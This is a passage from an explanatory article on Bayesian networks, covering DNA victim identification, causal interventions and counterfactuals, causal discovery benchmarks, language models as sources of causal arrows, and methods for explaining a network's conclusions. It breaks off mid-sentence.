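Experts' initial answers are often wrong, according to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013). For the earlier version of Pathfinder, the expert Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never occur in most of the diseases. A probability of zero rules out a disease as soon as a pathologist reports the feature, so the system did badly on many cases. While evaluating it, Nathwani saw small numbers of these clusters in unexpected places, looked out for them over the next year and then supplied better probabilities.

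A mistake in the graph can be harder to notice. Necrotizing lymphadenitis has two subtypes. One always involves dead tissue and sometimes large numbers of plasma cells, while the other may lack dead tissue but never has large numbers of plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore fits neither subtype. But if a network has only one value for the whole disease and treats the two features as independent given the disease, it will still give the disease some probability. Each table entry could be correct, but the features are independent only within each subtype, not when the subtypes are combined.

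With enough data, a program can fill in the tables by counting. Suppose 50 patients in a hospital's records have had both a stroke and a loss of neurons, and 48 of them have dementia. The estimated probability of dementia for such patients is then 48/50, or 0.96. Estimates from small groups are less reliable. If there were only two such patients and both had dementia, the estimate would be 1. A common remedy is to add an imaginary patient for each possible outcome, which changes this estimate to 3/4.

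Programs can also learn the graph. Mihaljević and colleagues describe two main approaches. One tests which variables are conditionally independent and omits the arrows between them. The other starts with a graph and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses an arrow whenever this improves a score that rewards fit to the data and usually penalizes complexity. Researchers can combine either approach with expert knowledge, for instance by requiring an arrow they are sure about.

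### A network for identifying the missing

I-Familia, a service of the international police organization INTERPOL, compares DNA from unidentified bodies with DNA from relatives of missing people. It runs on software called Bonaparte, according to INTERPOL's *I-Familia* page. Bonaparte uses Bayesian networks, as its developers describe in *Bayesian networks for victim identification on the basis of DNA profiles* (Bruijning-van Dongen, Slooten and colleagues). It was designed to generate these networks automatically from DNA profiles and family trees (Netherlands Forensic Institute, *Wob verzoek inzake Bonaparte software*, 2026).

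Genetics supplies most of the probabilities that an expert would otherwise have to estimate. For each DNA marker, a child inherits one of the mother's two versions and one of the father's, each with probability ½. For people whose parents are not in the tree, the probabilities come from how common each version is in the population.

Laurent (2022), in *I-Familia*, gives an example that shows how much this last number can matter. One person has version 17 of a marker twice, and a possible parent has versions 15 and 17. Let p be the share of version 17 in the population. If the two really are child and parent, the parent passed on a 17 with probability ½, and the other parent supplied the second 17 with probability p. An unrelated person would have two 17s with probability p². The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if they are related, is therefore

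½p / p² = 1 / (2p)

The ratio is 3.88 with European frequencies and 1.81 with African ones. A single marker is weak evidence either way, but the ratios for independent markers multiply, so using the wrong frequencies could make a match look much stronger or weaker than it is.

Analysts can see this assumption and account for it. INTERPOL starts with worldwide frequencies compiled from 369 populations, then checks the result using national or continental frequencies. Its forensic experts interpret each possible match before they notify the countries involved, which can then compare dental records or personal belongings. Laurent also lists errors in the family tree, such as supposed full siblings who are half-siblings, among the possible reasons for a puzzling result. Such an error would make the graph wrong even if every frequency were right.

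In October 2020, police in Rome requested a search for a person missing since April 2004. The search used DNA from two of the person's children and produced I-Familia's first confirmed international match, with a body that Croatian police had found in the Adriatic in the month of the disappearance. I-Familia was still in use in late 2025, when Laurent described recent matches at a security trade fair in Paris. More than 100 countries now contribute to INTERPOL's DNA databases, according to the fair's organizer, Milipol (2025).

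### The same probabilities with the arrow reversed

In a family tree, there is no doubt about which way the arrows should point, because parents pass DNA to their children. Often, though, the probabilities alone don't settle the direction. Take the two-disease example and leave B out of the graph. Someone could draw the remaining arrow either way:

| Graph | Tables |
|---|---|
| A → symptom | P(A) = 0.10; P(symptom given A) = 1; P(symptom given no A) = 0.05 |
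| Symptom → A | P(symptom) = 0.145; P(A given symptom) = 0.69; P(A given no symptom) = 0 |

Apart from rounding, both networks define the same joint distribution. The probability of A and the symptom together is 0.10, the probability of the symptom without A is 0.045, and the probability of neither is 0.855. A doctor who uses one variable to predict the other will get the same answer from either network, and no number of patient records on these two variables alone could show which arrow is right.

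Pearl and Russell make the same point with fire and smoke. An arrow in either direction can represent any joint distribution of the two, but only the arrow from fire to smoke is causal. Even explaining away is a pattern in the probabilities, and Druzdzel (2013) notes in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that the variables involved don't strictly have to be causes and effects. People may still read every arrow as a cause. Mihaljević and colleagues warn that an arrow's direction can confuse untrained users when it has no causal meaning. Someone who read the arrow from the symptom to A as causal would conclude that a drug that suppresses the symptom also prevents the disease.

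## When the arrows of a Bayesian network stand for causes

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

The networks A → symptom and symptom → A fit the same patient records, but if their arrows stand for causes, they predict different effects for a drug that suppresses the symptom. After taking the drug, 10% of patients will still have A if A causes the symptom, but none will if the symptom causes A.

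Giving the drug is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting the variable X to the value x from outside. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as surgery on the graph. It removes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows and conditional probabilities as they were. In the formula for the joint distribution, the factor for the variable Xₖ therefore drops out:

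P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = x)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), for every i except k

This holds for every combination of values in which Xₖ is x, and all other combinations have probability zero. Observing X is different because X is then evidence about its own causes. A doctor who sees the symptom has more reason to suspect A, but one who produces it with a drug learns nothing about A.

The formula assumes that the intervention affects other variables only through X. A drug that suppressed the symptom and also cured A directly would break this assumption. The formula also assumes that the graph includes all confounders. If both assumptions hold, the graph and the joint distribution are enough to answer any question about the effect of an intervention, as *Causal programming* (2018) explains.

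### A treatment that seems to do harm

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 30 of 100 recover (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 350 of 500 recover (70%) |

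Treatment helps both severely and mildly ill patients, but treated patients as a whole recover less often than untreated patients because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, with arrows to both treatment and recovery. Treatment also has an arrow to recovery.

To find the effect of treating everyone, drop the factor for treatment. Half of the patients are still severe, so

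P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The observed 0.58 for treated patients is an average of the same two recovery rates with different weights. Among the patients whom doctors chose to treat, 80% were severe, so the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

Suppose a program predicts recovery using only whether a patient was treated. It gives a treated patient a 58% chance and explains that the chance is low because the patient was treated. The explanation is faithful to the program, since deleting the treatment from the record would raise the prediction to 70%. But it is false about the patient, because treatment improved the patient's chance of recovery. If the hospital stopped treating people because of this explanation, recoveries would fall from 640 to 550 per thousand.

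Statisticians' use of "explain" can lead to the same mistake. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* (Cox, 2021) gives an example in which fathers' heights "explain" about 7.5% of the variation in their children's heights. If tall men tended to marry tall women and only the mother's height affected the child's, the figure could still be the same, but making fathers taller would not change their children's heights.

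The graph only helps if it includes severity. If treatment and recovery were the only variables, the formula would return the misleading figures of 0.58 and 0.70 as though they were effects. A randomized trial avoids this problem even if nobody measures severity, because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. This removes the influence represented by the arrow from severity to treatment, so with enough patients the recovery rates would be close to 0.70 and 0.55.

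### What would have happened to one patient

Pearl arranges questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a medical example of each: what a symptom indicates about a disease, whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache. Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that observational data alone can't answer questions about interventions. Past sales figures, for example, don't show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers may react to the change.

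The question about the headache that has already stopped is a counterfactual. It concerns one particular case and asks what would have happened had something been different. The tables of a causal Bayesian network are not enough to answer it. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, define as a set of equations, one for each variable:

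Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ)

The noise term Nⱼ represents everything outside the model that affects Xⱼ. Together, the values of the parents and the noise determine Xⱼ. Kugler and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* describes models without this assumption, in which correlated noise represents unmeasured common causes.

In the hospital example, the noise for recovery includes anything besides severity and treatment that matters, such as a patient's genes. For severe patients, it comes down to which of four groups a patient belongs to. Here are two structural causal models that divide severe patients differently:

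| Severe patients who would | If treatment never harms | If treatment harms some |
|---|---|---|
| recover either way | 30% | 0% |
| recover only with treatment | 20% | 50% |
| recover only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| not recover either way | 50% | 20% |

In both models, 50% of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without it. Both therefore fit the hospital's records and would fit the results of any randomized trial.

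Consider a severe patient who was treated and recovered. Was the treatment necessary? The calculation has three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calls abduction, action and prediction. In the model where treatment never harms, they go as follows:

1. Infer the noise. The patient recovered with treatment, so they belong either to the 30% who recover either way or to the 20% who recover only with treatment. The probabilities are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
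2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for treatment with "untreated".
3. Recompute. The patient still recovers if they are in the group that recovers either way, and otherwise does not.

The probability that the treatment was necessary is therefore 0.4. In the model where treatment harms some patients, everyone who recovers with treatment belongs to the group that needs it, so the probability is 1.

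Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general limits. If there is no confounding, r₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and r₀ is the lower rate without it, then

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ probability that treatment was necessary ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

For severe patients, the limits are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.5 = 1. No amount of data on treatment and recovery could narrow this range, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. If we assume that treatment never harms anyone, the probability is exactly the lower limit, 0.4.

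The range is narrower for a mild patient who was treated and recovered. It runs from 0.11 to 0.22, so the treatment probably wasn't necessary whichever model is right. Causal knowledge can also narrow the range. If nobody knows how ill the patient was, Tian and Pearl's limits, calculated from the hospital's records and a trial together, are 0.31 and 1. Calculating the limits separately for severe and mild patients and then averaging them lowers the upper limit to 0.76. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the graph to tighten such limits.

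The difference matters in court. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a harmful exposure only if it more than doubled the risk. Without confounding, an exposure that more than doubles the risk was more likely than not necessary for the harm, but a smaller increase doesn't rule this out. For example, treatment multiplies a severe patient's chance of recovery by only 1.67, yet all the treated severe patients who recovered may have needed it to recover.

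These gaps are normal. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data alone cannot answer some questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

### A counterfactual approach to diagnosis

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020), researchers at the company Babylon Health tested whether counterfactuals could improve diagnosis. They argue that a doctor wants to find the disease that is causing the symptoms, which may not be the most probable disease. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients but is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, so a good doctor would suggest something like angina.

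They used a Bayesian network of hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors. Doctors and epidemiologists had supplied its probabilities from published data and expert estimates. The network was a "noisy-OR" model, in which each disease a patient has may independently trigger a symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease triggers it. The model also assumes that a disease never prevents a symptom. Like the assumption that treatment never harms, this lets the researchers calculate exact counterfactual probabilities instead of ranges.

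Richens and colleagues compared the standard algorithm, which ranked diseases by their probability given the evidence, with two counterfactual rankings on the same network. Expected disablement is the expected number of the patient's symptoms that would disappear if the disease were cured. Expected sufficiency is the expected number that would remain if every other cause were removed. In the earlier network with diseases A and B, the probability of A given the symptom was 0.69. The expected disablement of A is only 0.095/0.145 = 0.66, because curing A would not remove the symptom in patients who also have B.

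The test set contained 1,671 cases, each written by one doctor and checked by others. Forty-four other doctors each diagnosed at least 50 cases, listing as many possible diseases as they liked for each case. The algorithms had to return a list of the same length as the doctor's for each case, and a diagnosis counted as correct if the list included the true disease.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
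| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.52% |
| Ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

Expected disablement did almost as well. The counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher than the standard ranking did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. The improvement was larger for rare diseases. When only the top choice counted, accuracy was just 2.5% higher.

Because both algorithms used the same network, the difference in their results must come from what each one calculated. But each case simulated a single disease, which may favor a method that looks for a disease to explain the symptoms. Real patients can have several illnesses and incomplete records. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health. The original article declared no competing interests, but an *Author Correction* (2021) disclosed their employment and made the test data and code public.

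### The same records with different arrows

Richens and colleagues relied on medical knowledge to place the arrows. People who lack such knowledge may try to learn the arrows from data, which is the aim of causal discovery.

The hospital example shows why this is difficult. The table could have the same numbers but record "high" and "normal" blood pressure instead of "severe" and "mild" cases. If doctors measured blood pressure before deciding whom to treat, it is a confounder, and the recovery rate would be 0.70 if everyone were treated and 0.55 if no one were. The thousand records then support giving the treatment. If doctors measured blood pressure afterwards and the treatment raises it, the arrow runs from treatment to blood pressure, and nothing in the graph confounds treatment and recovery. The observed recovery rates, 0.58 with treatment and 0.70 without, are then the rates that intervening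 would produce, so the same records support withholding the treatment.

Graphs are Markov equivalent if they can represent the same joint distributions. Verma and Pearl (1990) show in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same uncoupled colliders, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Both blood pressure graphs link every pair of variables, so neither has an uncoupled collider. All six ways of drawing these three arrows without a loop are therefore equivalent.

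With fewer links, data can sometimes reveal a direction. Verma and Pearl compare four graphs:

- a → b → c
- a ← b → c
- a ← b ← c
- a → b ← c

In the two chains and the fork, a and c are independent once b is known, whereas in the collider they are independent only while b is unknown. Data could therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but not those three from one another.

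Verma and Pearl turn this into a method for recovering a graph. For each pair of variables, the program looks for a set of other variables that makes the pair independent, and links the pair if no such set exists. Then, for each unlinked pair that shares a neighbor, it checks whether adding the neighbor to the set makes the pair dependent. If so, the neighbor must be a collider, and the program points both links at it. Finally, it directs any other link that would create a loop or a new uncoupled collider if it pointed the other way, and leaves the rest undirected. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains, the directed links are the causal relations that all the equivalent graphs share.

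### What causal discovery takes for granted

Even these partial results depend on assumptions, including causal sufficiency, which means that there are no hidden confounders. Verma and Pearl note that if every graph that fits the data has an arrow from a to b, but b happened before a, an unknown common cause may be responsible. They extend their method to allow for hidden causes, but a link may then stand for a common cause instead of an effect of one variable on the other.

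Another assumption is faithfulness, which here means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not that an explanation is faithful. It fails when two influences cancel out. In the earlier example, if doctors treat two-thirds of the severe patients and one-third of the mild ones, with the same recovery rates as before, 63% of both treated and untreated patients recover, although treatment still helps both groups. Verma and Pearl's method would find treatment and recovery independent and draw no link between them. Since treatment and recovery are dependent among patients of equal severity, it would then make severity a collider, with arrows into it from both. The graph would therefore show recovery affecting how ill the patient was at the start.

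Verma and Pearl cite a proof that, under reasonable assumptions, an exact cancellation like this has probability zero. But with a limited number of patients, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one. Kugler and colleagues explain that faithfulness alone can't guarantee that a method will reach the right graph at any fixed rate as data accumulate. A stronger version of faithfulness rules out near-cancellations, but a large share of possible models violate it, and that share grows as graphs get larger and denser.

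Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers often choose such assumptions by convention, even though many are untestable. They suggest taking other assumptions more seriously, such as the order in which things happened. Knowing that order would settle the blood pressure example, where someone only has to find out whether doctors measured blood pressure before or after treatment.

Simulations can make a discovery method look better than it is. Researchers often test these methods on artificial data because they know the true graph. In many of these simulations, a variable's variance tends to increase along the causal order, so a program can do well just by sorting the variables by variance. Kugler and colleagues compared two algorithms, DirectLiNGAM and FLOP. DirectLiNGAM can direct every arrow when effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, while FLOP is designed only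 to find the set of equivalent graphs. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP did better even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Random graphs usually have few equivalents, so FLOP could pick one at random and get most arrows right. A chain of 50 variables without colliders has 50 equivalent graphs. On these chains, FLOP found the links but had to guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better.

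### How well discovery works on real data

Tests on real data are harder to set up because the true causes must already be known. The simplest tests use pairs of variables where it is known which one causes the other, such as the Tübingen pairs. Discovery methods for two variables need extra assumptions about the shape of the relationship or the noise. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that two such methods, SLOPPY and HECI, each got the direction right for 60.3% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rises to nearly 70% when some pairs are weighted more than others.

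*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) tests 12 causal discovery methods on measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells. The methods' graphs had between 12 and 30 errors (missing, extra or reversed arrows) when compared with a 17-arrow graph that biologists broadly accept. A random graph had 33 errors. A graph with no arrows would have 17, and only seven of the 12 methods had fewer than that.

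A larger test, in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026), uses data on 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. The data cover 71 kinds of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements. Without seeing these data, three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items. They classified 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct, and left uncertain pairs out of the test.

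For each action, the researchers measured how often a method ranked a direct pair above one that was not direct, where 0.5 is chance. Discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, while a simple correlation over time scored 0.824. These scores are partly due to some financial items responding to many different actions. When the researchers compared only pairs with the same financial item, the best discovery method scored 0.579 and correlation scored 0.643. The discovery scores are biased upward because the researchers used the annotators' answers to choose each method's settings.

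Jonnalagedda and colleagues also looked for reasons for these results. Most of the direct pairs, 132 of 222, involve actions too rare for a simple comparison to detect a small effect reliably. Companies often take several actions in the same quarter, which makes their effects hard to separate, and a few extreme values dominate some of the financial items. The annotators' graph may also contain errors, since all three agreed on only 95 of the pairs classified as direct. But if the graph is even roughly right, a company could not rely on these methods to learn the effects of its actions.

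In 2021, Cox wrote that current methods could not yet fully automate causal discovery with high reliability. These newer results suggest that this is still true. A graph learned from observational data is better treated as a set of hypotheses, and an explanation based on it as a hypothesis too.

### Language models as a source of arrows

Language models can suggest arrows because people have written a lot about causes and effects. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, compared three language models with causal discovery methods on 26 published networks from fields such as medicine, ecology and engineering. The language models proposed causal links from disguised variable names, with short descriptions added in half of the requests. The discovery methods received 10,000 rows of artificial data from each network.

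| | Language models | Discovery methods |
|---|---|---|
| True arrows found | 60% | 80% |
| Direction correct, among those found | 96% | 77% |

Data can show that two variables are related but often not which way the arrow between them should point, whereas general knowledge is enough to tell that rain causes runoff and not the reverse. Averaging the two sources gave a more accurate graph than either source alone for 22 of the 26 networks. The data were clean and had no hidden confounders, so the discovery methods would probably do worse in practice.

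A language model may also have seen a test network's arrows in its training data. Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease, has been a standard test since before language models existed. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano could reproduce Asia's arrows almost perfectly from the name alone, but had memorized little or nothing of four other networks. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on Asia and on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts published after the model's training data ended. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missing and false arrows, was 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Combining its answers with a discovery method raised the Alzheimer's score to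 0.67.

Memorization doesn't explain every good result. *DMCD* (2026) presents another method for combining a language model with statistical tests, and its checks found no sign that the model had memorized the test graphs. Kitson and Constantinou likewise found that the benefit of combining the sources was no greater for networks that a language model could recognize.

Large networks are a further difficulty. On Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables and 46 arrows, *CauScientist* (2026) reports 61.8 errors for a language model alone, 19.4 for a discovery method and 17.8 for the two combined. The language model did worse than a graph with no arrows, which would have 46 errors. Kitson and Constantinou chose small, cheap models, and Srivastava and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 era, so the best current models may do considerably better.

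The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In Kitson and Constantinou's test, only 7% of the false arrows that language models proposed were true arrows in reverse. Another 31% linked a cause to an indirect effect, and 30% linked two variables with a common cause. An arrow to an indirect effect may do little harm, since changing the cause would often still change the effect. An arrow between two effects of a common cause is more dangerous, because someone who trusts it may intervene on one effect and find that the other doesn't change.

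## The explanations a Bayesian network can give

If the two-disease network gives a patient a 0.69 probability of having disease A, a doctor can look up every number behind this result but may still not see why it is 0.69 and not 0.10. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) sorts the many methods for explaining such results into three kinds. An explanation of the model shows what the network contains. An explanation of the evidence gives values of the unobserved variables that would account for the observations. An explanation of the reasoning shows how the observations led to a conclusion.

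Most of these explanations are post-hoc. Derks (2024), in *Explainable Bayesian networks*, calls Bayesian networks transparent models that would still benefit from better post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong about the model, but this applies to only some of the explanations here, because several methods calculate their answers exactly from the network's probabilities.

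### Explaining the model

The simplest explanation of a model is a drawing of its graph, with the probability tables available on request. When a graph is too large to read, programs such as GeNIe let users collapse a group of nodes into one. Programs can also express the probabilities in sentences. Lacave and Díez describe a method by Druzdzel and Henrion that chooses a phrase to fit each number, as in "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)".

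Elvira, a program from several Spanish universities, colors a network's arrows by the direction of their effect. An arrow is positive if a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely, whatever values the other parents have. In Charniak's household network, the arrow from bowel trouble to the dog being in the yard is positive because bowel trouble raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 when the family is out and from 0.30 to 0.97 when the family is at home. The color doesn't show that the increase is 9 percentage points in the first case and 67 in the second.

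Explanations of this kind help developers find mistakes in a network. For example, developers used Elvira to debug a medical network called HEPAR-II. The explanations can also help students learn about the subject. But they describe the network in general, so a doctor can't learn anything about a particular patient from them.

### Explaining the evidence

Suppose a patient in the two-disease network has the symptom, and the doctor wants to know what accounts for it. The standard answer is the most probable explanation, which is the combination of values for all unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. A common variant assigns values only to variables the user has chosen, such as diseases. *BayesL* (2025), a logical framework for querying and verifying Bayesian networks, supports both.

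The table compares five possible explanations of the symptom. Only the first three give a value to both diseases. The last column shows a ratio that another method uses.

| Possible explanation | Probability given the symptom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A present, B absent | 0.655 | 18.1 |
| A absent, B present | 0.310 | 9.6 |
| A and B both present | 0.034 | 7.1 |
| A present | 0.690 | 20 |
| B present | 0.345 | 10 |

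The most probable explanation is "A present, B absent". The absence of B doesn't help explain the symptom. It is in the answer because the method has to assign B a value, and most patients don't have B. This is harmless with two diseases, but a network with hundreds would return a list made up almost entirely of diseases the patient doesn't have. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, show the same effect in Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease. When the patient is short of breath, the most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, but also values for the X-ray and for a visit to Asia.

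A more serious problem is that the most probable explanation can depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, discuss the example of a Mr. Smith, who is healthy with probability 0.8. He usually goes hiking if he is healthy and stays at home if he isn't, and hiking is dangerous for him only when he is unhealthy. He survives his vacation. If the network has a single value for hiking, the most probable explanation of his survival is that he was healthy and went hiking, with probability 0.76. If the modeller replaces that value with 100 equally likely trails, nothing about Mr. Smith changes, but each combination of good health and a particular trail has a probability below 0.01. The most probable explanation then becomes that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, with probability 0.15.

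Allowing shorter explanations doesn't help if the most probable one is still chosen. Leaving out a variable never lowers the probability, so this favors the shortest explanations, which may explain nothing. In another of Yuan and colleagues' examples, current can flow through a circuit if gate A is defective, or if gate B is defective together with gate C or D. When a current is observed, the most probable statement about a single gate is that D is working properly, with a probability of 0.699, but this doesn't explain why current is flowing.

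Yuan and colleagues propose the Most Relevant Explanation instead. It may mention any number of the target variables, and it maximizes the ratio in the last column of the table:

P(evidence | x) / P(evidence | not x)

Here x is the proposed explanation and "not x" covers every other possibility. For "A present", the symptom is certain if x is true and has probability 0.05 if x is false, so the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. Adding "B absent" to the explanation leaves the numerator at 1. But "not x" now includes patients with both diseases, who also have the symptom, so the denominator rises to 0.055 and the ratio falls to 18.1. The Most Relevant Explanation is therefore "A present" alone.

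The ratio also equals the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of x. The odds of A are 1 to 9 before the doctor sees the symptom and 20 to 9 afterwards. A statement that was already likely, such as "D is working properly", gains little from the evidence, so it has a low ratio. Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that if the evidence makes x more probable, adding a variable that has no further bearing on the evidence always lowers the ratio. For Mr. Smith, "healthy" has the highest ratio, 1.34, however many trails the network lists.

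These ratios also reflect explaining away. In the circuit, "B and C defective" scores 42.6 and "A defective" scores 39.4, so each is a good explanation on its own. But once B and C are known to be defective, the ratio for adding a defective A is only 1.03.

The ratio's own weakness is that it can be high even for an improbable explanation. Suppose 30% of people have a common condition that produces a symptom in 20% of them, 5% of people without it have the symptom anyway, and one person in 10,000 has a rare disease that always produces it. For someone with the symptom, the ratio is about 10.5 for the rare disease and 4 for the common condition, so the rare disease is the Most Relevant Explanation. Yet its probability is only 0.1%, against 63% for the common condition, so a doctor needs both the ratio and the probability.

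Finding the best ratio also takes a lot of computation. An explanation can include each yes-or-no variable as present or absent, or leave it out, so 20 variables allow almost 3.5 billion explanations. Derks developed an approximate search that examines fewer candidates at each step and was about as accurate as the slower search she compared it with.

### Explanations that use only causes

Both methods use only the joint distribution. Lacave and Díez point out that reading the answer as an explanation assumes a causal network, but that the mathematics works on any network. For example, the graphs A → symptom and symptom → A give the same probabilities, so the ratio for A is 20 in both. If the symptom causes A, however, A does not explain why the patient has the symptom.

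*Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008) shows what can go wrong, using an example from Pearl about a drug that lowers everyone's chance of recovery. Among men, 70% recover without the drug and 60% with it. Among women, the figures are 30% and 20%. Half of the patients are men, and three-quarters of the men take the drug but only a quarter of the women do. As a result, the recovery rate is higher among patients who take the drug (50%) than among those who don't (40%).

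The most probable explanation for a patient's recovery is that the patient is a man who took the drug. The ratio method does better because its top explanation is just "male", with a ratio of 2.27. But "took the drug" has a ratio of 1.25, so the drug still counts as a weak reason for recovery under this method.

Nielsen and colleagues' alternative is a causal explanation tree. It replaces the probability of the outcome among people observed to have x with its probability under the intervention do(x). For the drug, this gives a recovery rate of 0.40 if everyone takes it and 0.50 if no one does. To choose the first variable in the tree, the method calculates how much information flows from each variable X to the observed outcome e. If e is the only observation, the formula is

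flow(X → e) = ∑ [P(x) P(e | do(x)) / P(e)] × log₂ [P(e | do(x)) / m]

where the sum runs over the values of X, and m is the average of P(e | do(x)), weighted by P(x). If X has no effect on e, then P(e | do(x)) equals m for every x, each logarithm is zero, and so is the flow. A variable that is merely correlated with the outcome therefore never enters the tree. In the drug example, the flow is 0.112 for sex and 0.009 for the drug, so the tree splits first by sex. It then repeats the calculation within each branch, treating the variables already chosen as set from outside, and stops when the remaining flows are too small.

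Each branch gets a score that compares the chance of recovery under those interventions with the overall chance of 0.45:

| Branch | Chance of recovery | Divided by 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Male, no drug | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| Male, drug | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Female, no drug | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Female, drug | 0.20 | 0.44 |

(Nielsen and colleagues report the logarithm of the last column, so a negative score means the branch makes the outcome less likely.) The man who took the drug no longer comes first, and the table shows that he recovered despite the drug.

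They found a similar difference on the Asia network when they asked for an explanation of an abnormal chest X-ray. The causal explanation tree and an earlier, non-causal kind both started with lung cancer. For patients without lung cancer, the non-causal tree went on to shortness of breath and bronchitis, neither of which affects the X-ray in this network. The causal tree went on to tuberculosis, which does affect the X-ray.

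These answers require a graph in which every arrow has a direction and no confounder is missing, which is more than causal discovery can usually provide. There is also little evidence that the trees give better explanations. Nielsen and colleagues tried them on three small networks and judged the results by whether they made sense. Yuan and colleagues object that the method adds one variable at a time, so it can miss causes that matter only in combination. In the circuit, it returns "A defective" instead of the slightly better "B and C defective".

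### Explaining the reasoning

A user who accepts the diagnosis may still ask how the program reached it. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the rules it had applied, but researchers later showed that its method for handling uncertainty was inconsistent and could give wrong results. A Bayesian network handles uncertainty correctly, but Lacave and Díez note that its reasoning is harder to explain because it follows probability theory rather than imitating how a person would argue. It adds up the probabilities of all the situations that fit the evidence, and this sum contains no sequence of reasoning steps to list.

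One difficulty is that the effect of an observation can depend on the order in which the observations are entered. Suppose a patient has the symptom and a positive test for B. If the doctor enters the symptom first, the program raises the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.69, and the test then brings it back to 0.10. If the doctor enters the test first, the probability stays at 0.10 throughout. An explanation could therefore accurately describe the same calculation as two strong pieces of evidence cancelling out or as two pieces of evidence making no difference.

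INSITE, an early system by Suermondt, avoids the question of order by leaving out observations and measuring how much the result changes. Without the test for B, the probability of A would be 0.69, and without the symptom it would still be 0.10. INSITE would therefore identify the test as the important finding. It then traces the paths in the graph through which the evidence affects the result, and shades those that conflict with the conclusion. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach further for clinical decisions.

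Another simplification keeps only the direction of each influence. Druzdzel and Henrion replace the tables with plus and minus signs and multiply the signs along each path, which yields sentences such as "A may cause B" or "B is evidence for A". This works well unless influences conflict. When Charniak sees the light on and hears no barking, the light is evidence that the family is out and the silence is evidence against it, so the signs alone give "unknown". The tables give a probability of 0.50 that the family is out, up from the 0.15 he started with.

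Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, tries to keep some of the numbers. His program finds the paths from each observation to the variable of interest and estimates how strongly each path supports a conclusion. It presents paths separately if their combined effect is close to the product of their separate effects, and otherwise merges them into one argument. On the Asia network, for a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, it produces an argument along these lines:

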